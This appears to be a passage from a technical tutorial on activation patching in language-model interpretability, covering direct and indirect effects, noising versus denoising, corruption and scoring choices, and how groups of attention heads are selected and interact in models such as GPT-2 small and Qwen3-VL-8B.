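$$\text{total effect} = \frac{13.1 - 0.14}{0.14} = \frac{13.1}{0.14} - 1 \approx 92.6$$

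If giving one head its "man" activation while the model reads the nurse sentence raised the ratio from 0.14 to 0.21, that head's indirect effect would be 0.21/0.14 − 1 = 0.5. The direct effect would come from running the model on the sentence about the man while holding the head at its "nurse" activation.

This scale is asymmetric, because doubling the ratio counts as an effect of 1 while halving it counts as −0.5, and no effect can be lower than −1. Sentences with a tiny starting ratio can therefore dominate an average. In GPT-2 small, the average total effect was 129 for professions stereotyped as female and 15 for those stereotyped as male. Vig and colleagues suggest that the female stereotypes are stronger, but the scale makes any such difference look larger than it would in logits.

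### When direct and indirect effects add up

The direct and indirect effects don't always add up to the total effect. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when treated with a drug, and whom the drug helps only in combination with aspirin. The drug makes this patient recover, so its total effect is 1. Without aspirin the drug does nothing, so the natural direct effect is 0. Aspirin without the drug presumably does nothing either, so the natural indirect effect is also 0.

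In a linear model this can't happen, because changing the mediator has the same effect whether or not the patient takes the drug. In any other model, the sum is guaranteed only if one of the two effects is measured from the other end:

$$\text{total} = \underbrace{Y(d, z_r) - Y(r, z_r)}_{\text{natural direct effect}} + \underbrace{Y(d, z_d) - Y(d, z_r)}_{\text{component's effect on the donor prompt}}$$

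*Decomposition of Total Effect with the Notion of Natural Counterfactual Interaction Effect* (2020) describes this split and its counterpart, which combines the natural indirect effect with a direct effect measured with the mediator held at its donor value.

Transformers are far from linear, as the interaction between attention weights and values showed, so Vig and colleagues were surprised to find that the direct and indirect effects of attention heads in GPT-2 roughly added up to the total effect. They showed that this happens when patching a head changes the ratio by the same amount in both sentences. They plotted one change against the other for every head and sentence in a set of sentences with ambiguous pronouns. The fitted line had a slope of 1.04, close to the expected 1, but an R² of 0.78, so individual cases often deviated from it. The effects probably added up more closely because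 the total effects were small and the paired sentences differed only in whether they said "he" or "she".

The choice of scale can also make components appear to interact. When Vig and colleagues patched single neurons in GPT-2 small, the effects added up to 4.0, but patching all neurons at once had an effect of 112.3. They concluded that the neurons reinforce one another. But neurons that don't interact at all in logits can produce the same pattern. Suppose ten neurons each raise the logit of "he" by 0.47 relative to "she". Each one alone multiplies the probability ratio by 1.6, which is an effect of 0.6, so the ten effects add up to 6. Together they raise the logit by 4.7 and multiply the ratio by about 110, which is an effect of 109. At least part of the reported reinforcement may therefore come from measuring in ratios.

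### Noising and denoising

Denoising copies clean activations into the corrupted run, as in the Eiffel Tower experiment, and measures how much of the clean behaviour returns. Noising copies corrupted activations into the clean run and measures how much of the clean behaviour disappears. Despite the names, neither requires random noise. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) calls noising "noisy-to-clean patching" and uses it to find the components a model needs.

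If the corrupted prompt is the recipient, the denoising effect is the natural indirect effect, and the noising effect is the total effect minus the natural direct effect. The two are equal only when the natural direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect. Otherwise, denoising and noising give different results, sometimes completely different ones.

Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with two imaginary circuits. Each has three components, A, B and C, and only C connects to the output. In one circuit C needs both A and B, while in the other either is enough.

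| Circuit | Patched component | Denoising | Noising |
|---|---|---|---|
| C needs A and B | A alone, or B alone | No effect | Answer lost |
| C needs A and B | C | Answer restored | Answer lost |
| C needs A or B | A alone, or B alone | Answer restored | No effect |
| C needs A or B | C | Answer restored | Answer lost |

When C needs both inputs, restoring A in the corrupted run has no effect because B is still corrupted, but corrupting A in the clean run breaks the circuit. When either input is enough, restoring A repairs the corrupted run, but corrupting A in the clean run does no harm because B still works. A researcher who patches in only one direction would therefore miss both A and B in one of these circuits. Pearl's patient is an example of the first circuit, with the drug as A and the aspirin as B. Denoising the aspirin has no effect, and noising it prevents the recovery.

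Many components add their contributions. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) calls this arrangement an ADDER gate, alongside the AND and OR gates above. Noising and denoising both detect every input to an ADDER gate, because each input makes a difference whatever the others do. Chen and colleagues point out that most methods for finding circuits rely on noising and so tend to miss parts of OR gates. They propose running both directions and comparing the results. A connection that only noising finds belongs to an AND gate, one that only denoising finds to an OR gate, and one that both find to an ADDER gate. This works only if the cutoff for counting an effect is equally strict in both directions. Otherwise an additive connection may pass one cutoff and fail the other, and so look like part of an AND or OR gate.

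van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, found a large asymmetry in a real model. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct a question with a document that either contained the answer or was irrelevant, and instructed it to cite the document only if it was relevant. Their score was the logit of the opening bracket of a citation minus the logit of a full stop. Corrupting head L15H8 alone removed more than 60% of the citation behaviour, but restoring a single head typically brought back only 10–30%. They infer that several conditions have to hold before the model cites a document, as in an AND gate. The numbers fit this explanation but don't identify the conditions. Van Dort and Heuss note that they would need path patching, which limits a patch to one connection, to learn which components depend on which.

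### Necessity and sufficiency

Heimersheim and Nanda describe denoising as a test of whether activations are sufficient to restore a behaviour, and noising as a test of whether they are necessary to maintain it. They explain the difference with an imaginary model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer raises the logit of "Prize" when both words are present there. The corrupted prompts are random words.

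Noising finds every component that matters, which here means the embeddings of both words, the head and the neuron, but denoising one component at a time finds only the neuron. Restoring the head's output brings back "Nobel", but "Peace" is still missing. The neuron's clean activation comes from a run in which both words were present, so restoring it is enough to bring back "Prize".

A component that restores the answer may therefore have computed little of it. Its clean activation already includes the results of everything before it, so the patch restores those results along with the component's own contribution. Heimersheim and Nanda say that successful denoising finds a cross-section of the circuit, a set of places through which all the required information passes. In this example, the neuron alone is a cross-section, while the full circuit also includes the head and both embeddings.

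Whether a patch is sufficient or a component is necessary also depends on the two prompts. The patch that turns "Rome" into "Paris" is sufficient only because the Colosseum prompt already leads the model to name a city. Noising shows that a component is necessary when the rest of the clean run stays available. If another component can compensate, noising a head may have little effect even when that head normally contributes most to the answer.

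### What the corrupted prompt changes

A patch traces only what differs between the two prompts, so small changes in wording can lead to quite different results. Heimersheim and Nanda list several ways to change the names in the John and Mary task, which researchers call indirect object identification. The clean sentence uses the names "John and Mary … John", and the answer is "Mary".

| Names in the corrupted sentence | What changes | What patching can trace |
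|---|---|---|
| John and Mary … Mary | The answer is now John, the first name | The answer's identity and position |
| Mary and John … Mary | The answer is now John, still the second name | The answer's identity, but not its position |
| Alice and Bob … Alice | The names are new, in the same pattern | Where the model represents the names |
| John and Mary … Alice | No name occurs twice | How the model detects a repeated name |
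| Alice and Bob … Charlie | The names are new, and none occurs twice | All the components involved in the task |

The alternative to swapping words is to add random noise to the embeddings of the important tokens, as Meng and colleagues did in causal tracing. Zhang and Nanda compared the two methods, using noise with three times the standard deviation of the embeddings. Noise is convenient because it needs no matching prompt, but the model never encountered such inputs in training. The results also depend on the amount of noise. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that with slightly weaker noise than Meng and colleagues used, a model can sometimes still find the right answer, so the patch has nothing to restore.

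In the factual recall experiment in GPT-2 XL, the middle-layer MLP peak largely disappeared without noise. The experiment used 145 pairs of prompts, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" and "Kinkakuji Temple is in the city of". When several neighbouring layers were restored at once, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with swapped subjects. Noise doesn't always exaggerate the effects, though. For addition and subtraction in GPT-J, the effects were up to four times as concentrated with swapped numbers as with noise, and for multiplication the two methods nearly agreed.

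### Four ways to score the answer

Let $a$ be the correct answer to the clean prompt, $w$ a chosen wrong answer and $\ell$ a logit. For a denoising patch, the most common scores are:

- *Probability:* the gain is $P_{\text{patched}}(a) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(a)$.
- *Logit difference:* with $LD = \ell(a) - \ell(w)$, the gain is $LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}$.
- *Normalised recovery:* this is the gain in logit difference as a share of the gap between the two unpatched runs, so 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery.
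- *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:* this measures how far one probability distribution is from another across the whole vocabulary. The gain is the reduction in distance from the clean run.

The formulas for the last two are:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

$$\text{KL gain} = D(P_{\text{clean}} \,\|\, P_{\text{corrupted}}) - D(P_{\text{clean}} \,\|\, P_{\text{patched}}), \qquad D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_t P(t) \ln \frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$$

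Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most, because each vector that a component adds to the residual stream adds a fixed amount to the logit difference, apart from a final rescaling. The effect on probability depends on the starting probability. Adding 2 to a token's logit raises its probability from 50% to 88%, but from 0.1% to only 0.7%.

Taking the difference also cancels the effect of components that raise both answers' logits equally. In the John and Mary task, a head that boosts every name equally would increase the probability of "Mary" but leave the logit difference unchanged. Vig and colleagues' ratio has the same advantage because it equals $e$ to the power of the logit difference. Measured as a logit difference, the nurse sentence scores −1.98 and the sentence about the man scores 2.57, so the total effect is 4.55.

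KL divergence is useful when there is no single wrong answer to compare with or when the entire output matters, but it also picks up changes unrelated to the behaviour under study. Normalised recovery makes results easier to compare across prompts. It can be negative or greater than 1, and it becomes unstable when the two unpatched runs differ only slightly, because the denominator is close to zero. Van Dort and Heuss avoided this instability by using only examples in which the model clearly preferred a citation in one run and a full stop in the other.

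For the arithmetic task, an earlier study scored patches largely by the gain in the correct answer's probability divided by its probability in the corrupted run. With swapped numbers, Zhang and Nanda reproduced the study's extremely sharp peak in the MLP layers, but traced much of the sharpness to the denominator. The corrupted run gave the correct answer a tiny probability, so dividing by it magnified every difference between layers.

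### How these choices change the heads that patching finds

Zhang and Nanda ran the most detailed comparison on the John and Mary task in GPT-2 small. In 2022, Wang and colleagues had mapped the heads involved in this task, so Zhang and Nanda could check their results against that map. They corrupted the second "John" in 500 sentences, either by swapping in "Mary" or by adding noise. They then restored the output of one head at a time and counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average of all heads.

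| Corruption | Score | Heads that favour the correct answer | Heads that oppose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped name | Logit difference | L5H5, L7H9, L8H6, L8H10, L9H9 | L10H7, L11H10 |
| Swapped name | Probability | L5H5, L7H9, L8H6, L8H10, L9H9 | L10H7 |
| Swapped name | KL divergence | L5H5, L7H9, L8H6, L8H10, L9H9 | L10H7, L11H10 |
| Noise | Logit difference | L3H0, L5H5, L7H9, L8H6, L8H10, L9H9 | L10H7, L11H10 |
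| Noise | Probability | L3H0, L5H5, L7H9, L8H6 | L0H10, L10H7, L11H10 |
| Noise | KL divergence | L5H5, L7H9, L8H6 | L0H10, L10H7, L11H10 |

Four heads appear in every row, but L9H9 is missing from two. It is one of three heads known as Name Movers, which attend to a name and copy it to the output. L0H10 appears only with noise, and on the wrong side. Wang and colleagues had found that it helps with the task by attending from the second "John" to the first, which signals that the name is repeated. Zhang and Nanda saw this attention largely disappear when they added noise to the second "John".

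Noise also disrupted heads much later in the model. On clean sentences, the Name Movers put an average of 58% of their attention on the correct name. Swapping the name only reversed the two names' roles in this pattern. With noise, the heads put 26% of their attention on the correct name and 21% on the other. Zhang and Nanda then restored the values of the heads that normally steer the Name Movers. This gave a normalised recovery of 1.04 after a swap but only 0.49 after noise. They offer this as tentative evidence that noise damages the mechanism as well as removing the information about which name is correct.

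None of the six combinations of corruption and score found the other two Name Movers, L9H6 and L10H0. Zhang and Nanda therefore corrupted the first two names but not the third. Five of the six combinations then found all three Name Movers, but none found the heads that steer them, such as L8H6. This makes sense because swapping the second "John" keeps the same two candidates and changes only which one is correct, whereas changing the first two names changes what the Name Movers have to copy.

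Noise had a more severe effect on another task, in which GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17" and should prefer an ending above 45. The swapped version replaced 45 with 01. Over 300 prompts, only L7H10 and L9H1 were identified with every combination of corruption and score. L8H11, which earlier studies had also found, was identified under all three scores with a swap but under none with noise. With noise, L6H1 seemed to oppose the correct answers when scored by logit difference but to favour them when scored by probability or KL divergence.

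The choice of score can also change the relative size of effects at different tokens. In the factual recall experiment with swapped subjects, the summed MLP effects at the last subject token were 4.33 times those at the middle subject tokens in probability, but only 1.22 times in logit difference. With noise instead of swapped subjects, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the middle tokens had the larger effect when measured in logit difference.

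Some conclusions are less fragile. Vig and colleagues repeated many of their analyses with three other scores and found broadly the same patterns, though the effect sizes changed considerably. On one dataset, the total effect in GPT-2 XL was 4.2 times that in GPT-2 small by their original measure, but only 1.1 times by total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences in probability).

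### How probability can hide a harmful component

Head L11H10 lowers the score of the correct name, but Zhang and Nanda did not detect it when they corrupted the prompt by swapping a name and used probability as the score. Suppose there are only two possible answers and the corrupted run has a logit difference of −3.5. The correct answer then has a probability of 2.9%, so a patch can lower it by at most 2.9 percentage points.

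| Clean component inserted | Logit difference | Probability of the correct answer | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −3.5 | 2.9% | – |
| One that helps by 2 logits | −1.5 | 18.2% | +15.3 points |
| One that harms by 2 logits | −5.5 | 0.4% | −2.5 points |

The two components are equally strong, but the helpful one seems about six times as important when measured in probability. Even a component that harmed the correct answer by 20 logits could lower the answer's probability by at most 2.9 points. Patching in the opposite direction doesn't solve the problem. In a clean run with a logit difference of 3.5, removing the harmful component's contribution would raise the probability only from 97.1% to 99.6%.

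In Zhang and Nanda's experiment, the corrupted run gave the correct name an average probability of 0.03, so no head could have an effect below −0.03. A harmful head counted as detected only if its effect was below −0.027, so L11H10, at −0.022, was missed. Corrupting with noise instead raised the starting probability to 0.13, which left enough room to detect it. Replacing all three names with unrelated ones lowered the starting probability to 0.0005. Neither of the two harmful heads was then detected using probability, but both were still detected using the logit difference.

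### When a better logit difference is misleading

The logit difference has a different weakness. It rises when the correct answer's logit rises or the wrong answer's logit falls, and a patch that merely damages the model can cause the latter. Suppose the logit difference is 5 in the clean run and −5 in the corrupted run. If a patch disrupts the model until it prefers neither answer, the difference becomes 0, and the normalised recovery is (0 + 5)/(5 + 5) = 50%. The patch appears to restore half of the behaviour even though it carries no information about the correct answer. Noising has the same problem, since equally severe damage to the clean run would appear to remove half of the behaviour.

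Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend checking the two answers separately. The log probability of the correct answer is a useful second score because random damage doesn't usually raise it. But it barely changes once the model is almost certain, and it can't distinguish a component that favours "Mary" from one that favours names in general. Separate checks can also help interpret a genuine effect. Van Dort and Heuss couldn't always tell from their score whether a component encouraged a citation or discouraged the full stop that would otherwise have ended the sentence.

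### Practical advice

Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping words, and using noise only when no suitable replacement exists or the tokens can't be aligned. If a prompt has several important words, they advise corrupting different ones in turn. They also advise against using probability as the score, because it can miss harmful components.

Heimersheim and Nanda's advice depends on whether the experiment aims to find candidate components or test an explanation. To find candidates, they start with large pieces of the model, such as the residual stream at each layer, then move to single heads or neurons. They prefer prompts that differ in one narrow respect, which makes it easier to tell what a component responds to. Narrow differences also help with sensitivity. Denoising often finds too few components because one patch has to make up for everything the corruption changed, and noising often finds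 too many.

At this stage they want at least one score that changes smoothly and roughly in proportion to the logits. Accuracy is a poor choice because it changes only when the top answer does. If five heads each contribute a fifth of what is needed to change the answer, patching any one of them leaves accuracy at zero. If four have already been patched, the fifth appears to account for the whole change. Since calculating another score takes almost no computation compared with running the model, they suggest recording several and investigating any disagreement.

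Testing a proposed circuit requires corrupted prompts that together vary everything the circuit is supposed to handle. The researcher simultaneously replaces the activations of all components outside the circuit with their values from the corrupted prompts. If the explanation is right, the model should still behave as it did on the clean prompt. Accuracy is more useful here because it measures whether the model still gets the answer right. Full recovery is rarely realistic, and a larger circuit will usually recover more, so Heimersheim and Nanda judge the result together with the circuit's size. They consider 80% of the performance from 1% of the components more impressive than 90% from 10%.

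## Patching attention heads in groups

Testing a circuit means replacing many activations at once, and the effects of the separate replacements don't have to add up. The same is true of a handful of attention heads. A group patch gives several heads their donor values in the same run. The group's interaction is the effect of this joint patch minus the sum of the effects of patching each head alone:

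$$I(G) = E(G) - \sum_{h \in G} E(h)$$

A group patch takes one run per prompt however many heads it includes, so measuring an interaction takes only one more run per prompt once the single effects are known. Choosing the group is harder, because the 144 heads of GPT-2 small can form more than $10^{43}$ different groups. Researchers use the model's architecture, the single effects or an earlier analysis of the heads to narrow the choice.

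### How heads interact

Suppose a denoising patch has an effect of 1 if it fully restores the answer. Two heads, A and B, could then produce any of these results:

| Relation between the heads | A alone | B alone | Both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each contributes half | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| The answer needs both | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Either is enough | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| A affects the answer only through B | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

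In the last row, restoring A also repairs B, which reads A's output. Restoring A adds nothing once B has its clean output. Redundant heads and heads in a chain therefore give identical numbers. Noising can distinguish them, because corrupting a single head destroys the answer only if the two form a chain.

In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) prove that a group's interaction is the sum of a separate term for every subset of two or more heads. The term for a pair is the interaction defined above. The term for three heads is what remains of their joint effect after subtracting the three single effects and the three pair terms. A group of ten heads has 1,013 such terms, and a group of 26 has more than 67 million. Single effects, even combined with all the pair terms, therefore may not predict a group's joint effect.

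### All heads in a layer

The easiest way to group heads is by layer. Heads in the same layer can't feed into one another, although later components can still respond non-linearly to their combined change. GPT-2 small has only 12 layers, so patching all the heads in each layer together is a convenient coarse search before testing single heads.

The weakness of patching a layer's heads together is that they may have little in common. Layer 10 of GPT-2 small contains both L10H0, which copies the correct name in the John and Mary task, and L10H7, which lowers the correct name's score. A layer patch measures only the net effect of all twelve heads. Heads that do the same job may also be in different layers. The 16 heads that find the right panel in Qwen3-VL-8B are spread over seven layers, which have 224 heads in total.

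### Windows of neighbouring layers

If several layers each do part of a task, patching a window that covers all of them can reveal an effect too small to see in any one layer. Meng and colleagues used such windows to study factual recall in GPT-2 XL. Zhang and Nanda tested how much the use of windows contributed to the result for MLP layers. The same question arises for attention layers.

They added noise to the subject of each prompt, restored the MLP outputs at the subject's last token and measured the probability of the right answer. For each window of layers, they compared the effect of restoring all the layers together with the sum of the effects of restoring each layer alone. For example, they compared the effect of restoring a five-layer window centred on layer 4 with the sum of the individual effects for layers 2 to 6.

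| Layers in the window | Peak of the joint effect relative to the peak of the sum |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1.40 |
| 5 | 1.75 |
| 10 | 1.59 |

Interactions therefore account for roughly 30–40% of the peaks in the joint effect. With single-layer patches, the peak at layer 15 was fairly weak. Using probability as the metric likely explains part of the difference, since a probability that starts low rises faster as the logit increases. It can't easily explain the whole difference, because the joint peak was typically at least 20% higher across scores and corruption methods.

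Zhang and Nanda offer two other explanations. When a patch restores only one layer, the next MLP still adds an output based partly on corrupted input, whereas patching a window of layers replaces that output too. Alternatively, the layers may together carry out an important computation that none of them can do alone. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

Patching in windows also makes an effect harder to locate. Neighbouring windows of five layers share four layers, so one important layer can raise the result for five windows in a row. Zhang and Nanda recommend patching single layers first and using windows only if the single-layer effects seem small. A window's effect should then be treated as evidence about the whole window, not just the layer at its centre.

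### Heads that share keys and values

Many recent models use grouped-query attention, in which several heads have their own queries but share one set of keys and values. Mistral-7B has 32 heads per layer and eight sets of keys and values, so four heads use each set. These four heads are a natural group to patch together because replacing their shared keys changes all of them at once. They may also have similar functions, since they read from the same vectors.

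*A Implies B* (2024) describes an experiment with these groups on logic problems. A typical prompt contains the rules "A or B implies C" and "D implies E", the facts that A is true, B is false and D is true, and a question about the truth value of C. After six worked examples, Mistral-7B has to write a short proof, which should begin with "A". In the donor prompt, the question is about E instead, so the proof should begin with "D". The researchers patched head outputs and measured how far the logit difference between the two letters moved towards the donor's answer.

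When the researchers patched all four heads of a group together, heads 24 to 27 in layer 9 stood out, although none of the four had a large effect alone. They suggest that when only one head is patched, the others in its group may do similar work and outweigh the change. Heads 25 and 26 had slightly positive effects individually, and both attended from the variable in the question to the rule that determines its value, so the researchers added them to their proposed circuit.

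Shared keys alone don't explain this result, because the patch replaced the heads' outputs. Heads in different groups can be redundant in the same way, and a search limited to groups of four would miss them. The finished circuit does provide some support for the grouping, since in each of layers 9, 14, 16 and 19 it includes two heads that have the same role and share keys and values.

In another experiment, the researchers swapped the order of the two rules and patched only the keys. Replacing the keys shared by heads 20 to 23 in layer 15 noticeably worsened the model's predictions, although these heads hadn't stood out in the experiment that changed the question. Their attention patterns showed that they also attend to the relevant rule, but less accurately than the main rule-finding heads. The main weakness of patching shared keys is that one of the four heads may be responsible for the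 whole effect, and it takes further tests to show which heads matter.

Researchers can patch these heads separately. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* replaces each head's output before the final matrix $W_O$, where the heads no longer share anything. Gandikota and colleagues patched keys for one head at a time. They recalculated that head's attention scores with the donor's image keys and left the other three heads in its group with the original keys.

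### Ten heads that match all 144

The groups so far depend on the architecture, but Vig and colleagues chose heads by their effects. They used sentences from Winobias, a dataset that tests whether language systems rely on gender stereotypes to decide whom a pronoun refers to. One of their prompts is "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she". The continuation "was caring" suggests that "she" is the nurse, while "was screaming" suggests that "she" is the farmer. The score is the probability of the anti-stereotypical continuation ("was screaming") divided by that of the stereotypical one ("was caring"). For continuations of several tokens, Vig and colleagues used the geometric mean of the token probabilities.

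The donor sentence has "he" in place of "she". The researchers used pattern patches, replacing only each head's attention weights from the pronoun to the rest of the sentence. They excluded sentences in which changing the pronoun moved the score in the unexpected direction, then dropped the quarter of the remaining sentences with the smallest effects. For GPT-2 small, this left 87 of 160 sentences and raised the average total effect from 0.115 to 0.249. The results therefore describe sentences in which the model reacts fairly strongly to the pronoun.

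A few heads in the middle layers had much larger effects than the rest, which did not happen in a model with random weights. Of the three strongest, L5H10 attended to the stereotypical occupation, L5H8 to the words after it, and L4H6 to the other occupation.

Vig and colleagues then built groups in two ways:

- *Top-k selection* ranks the heads by their single effects and takes the first $k$.
- *Greedy selection* starts with no heads and repeatedly adds the one that increases the joint effect of the group most.

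In GPT-2 small, ten heads were enough to match the effect of patching all 144 together. The first six heads chosen by greedy selection were all in layers 4 and 5. Across four versions of GPT-2, 6–8% of the heads were enough on Winobias, and 4–5% on Winogender, a similar dataset. At 6%, the number of heads grows from about four in the smallest version to about 43 in GPT-2 large.

A group of heads can match the effect of patching all heads without reproducing the total effect of changing the pronoun. "He" and "she" also affect the continuation through other paths, such as the pronoun's own representation, and patching attention weights leaves out those effects even when every head is patched.

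### Why so few heads are enough

It might seem that the other 134 heads do nothing. But Vig and colleagues found that many heads reduce the effect, so the result for all heads is a net figure. Suppose the effects of 144 heads simply add up as follows:

| Heads | Effect of each | Combined effect | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest 10 | +2 | +20 | 20 |
| Next 40 | +0.2 | +8 | 28 |
| Next 54 | 0 | 0 | 28 |
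| Last 40 | −0.2 | −8 | 20 |

Patching the ten strongest heads has the same effect as patching all 144, but another 80 heads also influence the answer, and their effects happen to cancel out. The ten heads supply 71% of the positive effects, so they are not solely responsible for the result. Top-k selection matches the effect of patching all heads after adding only a few because it adds the heads with negative effects last.

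Vaidvanathan and colleagues found an even larger discrepancy in the John and Mary task. They ran GPT-2 small on clean prompts and replaced head outputs with those from prompts containing three unrelated names. Replacing the outputs of the 26 heads in the known circuit lowered the logit difference by about 4.7. Replacing those of all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68, so also replacing the other 118 reversed about a fifth of the drop.

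### When the single effects add up

On Winobias, the sum of all heads' individual effects differed from their joint effect by only 0.7–11.3%, depending on the version of GPT-2. Vig and colleagues concluded that the heads work mostly independently and contribute different things. But for neurons in GPT-2 small, the sum was 4.0 and the joint effect was 112.3.

Measuring effects as ratios can produce much of the gap between the neurons' joint effect and the sum of their single effects, even if the neurons act independently. This matters far less on Winobias, where the effects are much smaller. Suppose ten heads add equal amounts to the logit difference and together raise the ratio by 25%, about the total effect for GPT-2 small on Winobias. Each head alone raises it by 2.26%, so the single effects add up to 22.6%, about one tenth less than the joint effect. The contrast between the two experiments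 therefore doesn't show that heads are more independent than neurons.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues give another reason for the small interactions on Winobias, which is that the two sentences differ by a single pronoun. They treat one head and everything that bypasses it as a group of two. Its interaction is the part of the total effect left over after subtracting the natural direct and indirect effects. If the score varies smoothly, this interaction equals

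$$\text{INT} = \delta_M^\top \bar{H}\, \delta_B$$

Here $\delta_M$ is the change in the head's output between the two prompts, $\delta_B$ is the change in everything that bypasses the head, and $\bar{H}$ is an average of the score's second derivatives, which measure its curvature. Halving both changes cuts the interaction to about a quarter but the head's own effect only to about half, so interactions matter less when the prompts are similar. If the score is linear over the relevant range, $\bar{H}$ is zero and there is no interaction.

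The measurements fit this account. Without interactions, noising and denoising would rank the heads identically. In GPT-2 small, the rank correlation between the two rankings was 0.996 when the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural. It was 0.919 when the John and Mary prompts swapped names, but 0.509 when the corrupted prompts contained three unrelated names. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation with unrelated names was 0.15.

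### Top-k against greedy selection

If the heads' effects add up, top-k and greedy selection choose the same heads. This makes greedy selection hard to justify on data like Winobias, since choosing ten of 144 heads requires 1,395 patched runs per prompt, compared with 144 to measure each head's effect separately. For neurons, Vig and colleagues used only top-k selection because greedy selection would have required too much computation.

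The methods diverge when heads interact. Suppose a model has five important heads. A and B are redundant, with an effect of 5 whether one or both take their donor values. C has an independent effect of 3. D and E have no effect alone but an effect of 20 together. The task is to find the best pair:

| Method | Heads chosen | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k | A and B | 5 |
| Greedy | A and C | 8 |
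| Best possible | D and E | 20 |

Greedy selection avoids the redundant head because it measures what each head adds to those already in the group. But neither method finds D and E, because each appears useful only when patched with the other.

Greedy selection is guaranteed to reach at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible effect for a group of the same size if two conditions hold. Adding a head must never lower the group's effect, and the gain from adding a given head must never increase as the group grows (submodularity, or diminishing returns).

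The proof is short. Let $f^*$ be the effect of the best group of $k$ heads and $f(S)$ that of the heads chosen so far. Adding the entire best group to $S$ would raise the effect to at least $f^*$. With diminishing returns, the separate gains from its $k$ heads must add up to at least this increase, so one of them closes at least $1/k$ of the gap between $f(S)$ and $f^*$. Greedy selection does at least as well at every step. After $k$ steps, the remaining gap is at most

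$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{k}\right)^k f^* \le \frac{f^*}{e}$$

Attention heads don't meet either condition. Some lower the joint effect, and heads that depend on one another, such as D and E, have increasing returns. In the example, greedy selection achieves only 40% of the best value, and it would achieve a smaller share if D and E had a larger joint effect. Vig and colleagues acknowledge that their effects don't strictly satisfy either condition, but argue that they behave similarly enough for the method to be useful. A randomised version of greedy selection has a weaker guarantee, $1/e$ or about 37% of the best value, which holds even when heads can lower the effect but still requires diminishing returns. Vig and colleagues preferred the ordinary version because its results are easier to interpret.

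### Ranking 1,152 heads and patching the best together

Gandikota and colleagues used top-k selection to find the heads that locate a panel in an image strip. They first patched each of Qwen3-VL-8B's 1,152 heads alone on 200 pairs of runs. They ranked the heads by how much the patch raised the logit of the letter it was meant to produce, relative to the logit of the letter the model would otherwise have given. On another 100 pairs, they patched the top 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 128 heads together. They took the smallest group that produced the intended letter in at least 80% of cases and measured its success rate on 500 new pairs.

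They did this separately for queries, keys and whole outputs at the word that names the shape. Eight heads were enough for queries and for keys, and 16 for outputs. The three searches found mostly the same heads, 18 different ones in total, all in layers 15 to 21. This agreement makes it less likely that any of the lists is an accident of the ranking.

Patching more heads than this made almost no difference for keys and outputs, but made the query patch less successful. Some heads' queries contain both the donor's question and the location the model has already found in the donor's image. Even when only the eight chosen heads were patched, the model gave the letter from that location in 8.1% of cases.

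Gandikota and colleagues therefore ranked the heads again by how much each query transferred the question minus how much it transferred the location. Passing the 80% threshold then took 128 heads instead of eight. The larger group also separated the question from the location better, with the model giving the intended letter in 94.5% of cases and never the letter from the donor's location. So the number of heads that "suffice" depends heavily on the score used to rank them, and a small group may succeed partly because some of its heads also carry other information.

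A behavior doesn't always depend on a small group of heads. When several panels contained the requested shape, the model had to list their letters in order. Gandikota and colleagues found that it chose the next panel across layers 20 to 25, and that no small set of heads was responsible.

### Heads with the same role

Finally, researchers can group heads that earlier analysis suggests do the same job. This can make a group patch easier to interpret, because it tests a step of a proposed mechanism. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* gives an example with patterns of arbitrary tokens. In ABA patterns, the third token repeats the first, and in ABB patterns it repeats the second. The donor prompt contains ten examples of one pattern. The recipient prompt contains only the first two tokens of a new pattern, so nothing in it shows which rule applies.

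Yang and colleagues had previously described a circuit for this task in which induction heads work out the rule's next step and retrieval heads then produce the required token. The new experiments patched each of these groups alone and then both together. The interactions below follow from the reported accuracies, in percentage points:

| Model and pattern | No patch | Induction heads | Retrieval heads | Both | Interaction |
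|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2-2B, ABA | 1.0 | 31.0 | 17.5 | 56.0 | +8.5 |
| Gemma 2-2B, ABB | 7.5 | 41.5 | 42.5 | 72.5 | −4.0 |
| Llama 3.1-8B, ABA | 2.5 | 35.5 | 48.0 | 72.0 | −9.0 |
| Llama 3.1-8B, ABB | 1.0 | 37.0 | 45.0 | 84.5 | +3.5 |
| Qwen 3-4B, ABA | 0.0 | 6.5 | 15.5 | 44.0 | +22.0 |
| Qwen 3-4B, ABB | 2.5 | 51.5 | 60.0 | 85.0 | −24.0 |

For Gemma on ABA patterns, patching the two groups separately gains 30.0 and 16.5 points, and patching them together gains 55.0, so the interaction is 8.5 points. Each figure is based on 200 prompts, so interactions of this size could be due to chance. Qwen's two interactions are too large to be due to chance, but they have opposite signs even though the model and the types of head are the same.

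The use of accuracy as the score is a likely reason for the difference between the two patterns. On ABB patterns, Qwen's separate gains add up to 106.5 points, but accuracy can rise by only 97.5, so the interaction has to be negative. On ABA patterns, each patch alone may bring the right token closer to first place without often getting it there, and accuracy doesn't measure that progress. A smoother score, such as the logit difference, would be needed to tell whether the groups interact differently on the two patterns.

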